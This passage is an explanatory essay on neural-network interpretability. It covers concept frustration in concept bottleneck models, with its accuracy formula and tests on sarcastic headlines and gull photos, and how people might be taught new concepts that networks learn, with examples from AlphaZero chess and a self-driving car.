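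Suppose the two polar distances have a similarity of −0.2 to each other, and similarities of −0.6 and −0.5 to depth. Since both similarities to depth are negative, their product is positive (0.30), and we would expect the two distances to be similar to each other. But their similarity is negative, so the pair has a frustration of 0.30.

Parisini and colleagues also work out how much a missing concept costs in a simple model where concepts follow bell curves and the answer depends on their weighted sum. The best possible accuracy using only the known concepts is

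½ + (1/π) arctan √(R/U)

R is the useful signal the known concepts carry, including the information they give about the missing concept, and U is the rest of the signal plus noise. If R and U are equal, accuracy is 75%. Frustration does harm mainly by making the missing concept's signal oppose the signal from the known concepts, which lowers R.

In 600 artificial datasets, frustration made concept bottleneck models and their concept scores less accurate, while ordinary classifiers did about as well with frustration as when the hidden concepts reinforced the known ones. The measure was also higher when the researchers built a conflict into the data. This is puzzling because an ideal classifier for these data would have slopes that all point the same way, so the measure would be zero with or without a conflict. The differences must come from how the trained classifiers fell short of the ideal,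 so it's hard to tell what a given score would mean for another network.

One test on real data used sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing one was how intense the sentiment was. The other test used photographs of gulls and terns, with white upperparts and a gull-like shape as the known concepts and a solid wing pattern as the missing one. In both tests, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the two known ones, with a p-value of 0.0488.

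This evidence is borderline because it rests on ten overlapping splits of each dataset. The researchers also knew the missing concept in advance, had a name for it and chose it because it would conflict with the others. In practice, an engineer would get a pair of conflicting concepts and an unnamed direction to investigate, but no warning about a missing concept that matters to the decision without making the known ones conflict.

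### Teaching a word for the pattern

The engineer with the puzzling car could use the chess researchers' method and add the control group they lacked. She would give the pattern a made-up name and show people pictures that activate it, alongside similar pictures that don't. A second group would practise on pictures sorted by an unrelated pattern. If the first group sorts new pictures much better than the second, people have learned the concept. If they can also predict when the car will stop, and erasing the pattern keeps the car from braking, the new word belongs in an explanation.

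A made-up name helps only people who have learned what it means. A passenger who has never seen the engineer's pictures would not understand it. Hewitt and colleagues borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, that people can learn things just beyond what they can already do if someone helps them. A grandmaster may be able to learn a concept that is far beyond a beginner.

Teaching people such a concept is most likely to work when it recombines familiar ideas, as AlphaZero's bishop move did, and when examples of it are easy to collect. The chess result can't be extended to everything a network learns, because the researchers first discarded nearly all the directions they found and kept only those that another network could learn from a small set of examples.

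Some gaps may remain however good the teaching is. The code that worked on random noise probably depended on differences between pixels that people can't see. An instrument could display these differences, but users would then be relying on its reading and could not check the concept against the picture. A pattern might also combine thousands of weak cues with no regularity that a person could pick up from examples, so people would have to memorise the cases one by one. And people may learn to recognise a pattern without being able to describe it, as with faces. They could then confirm that the car had reacted to it, but if a passenger asked what it was, they could only give its name.
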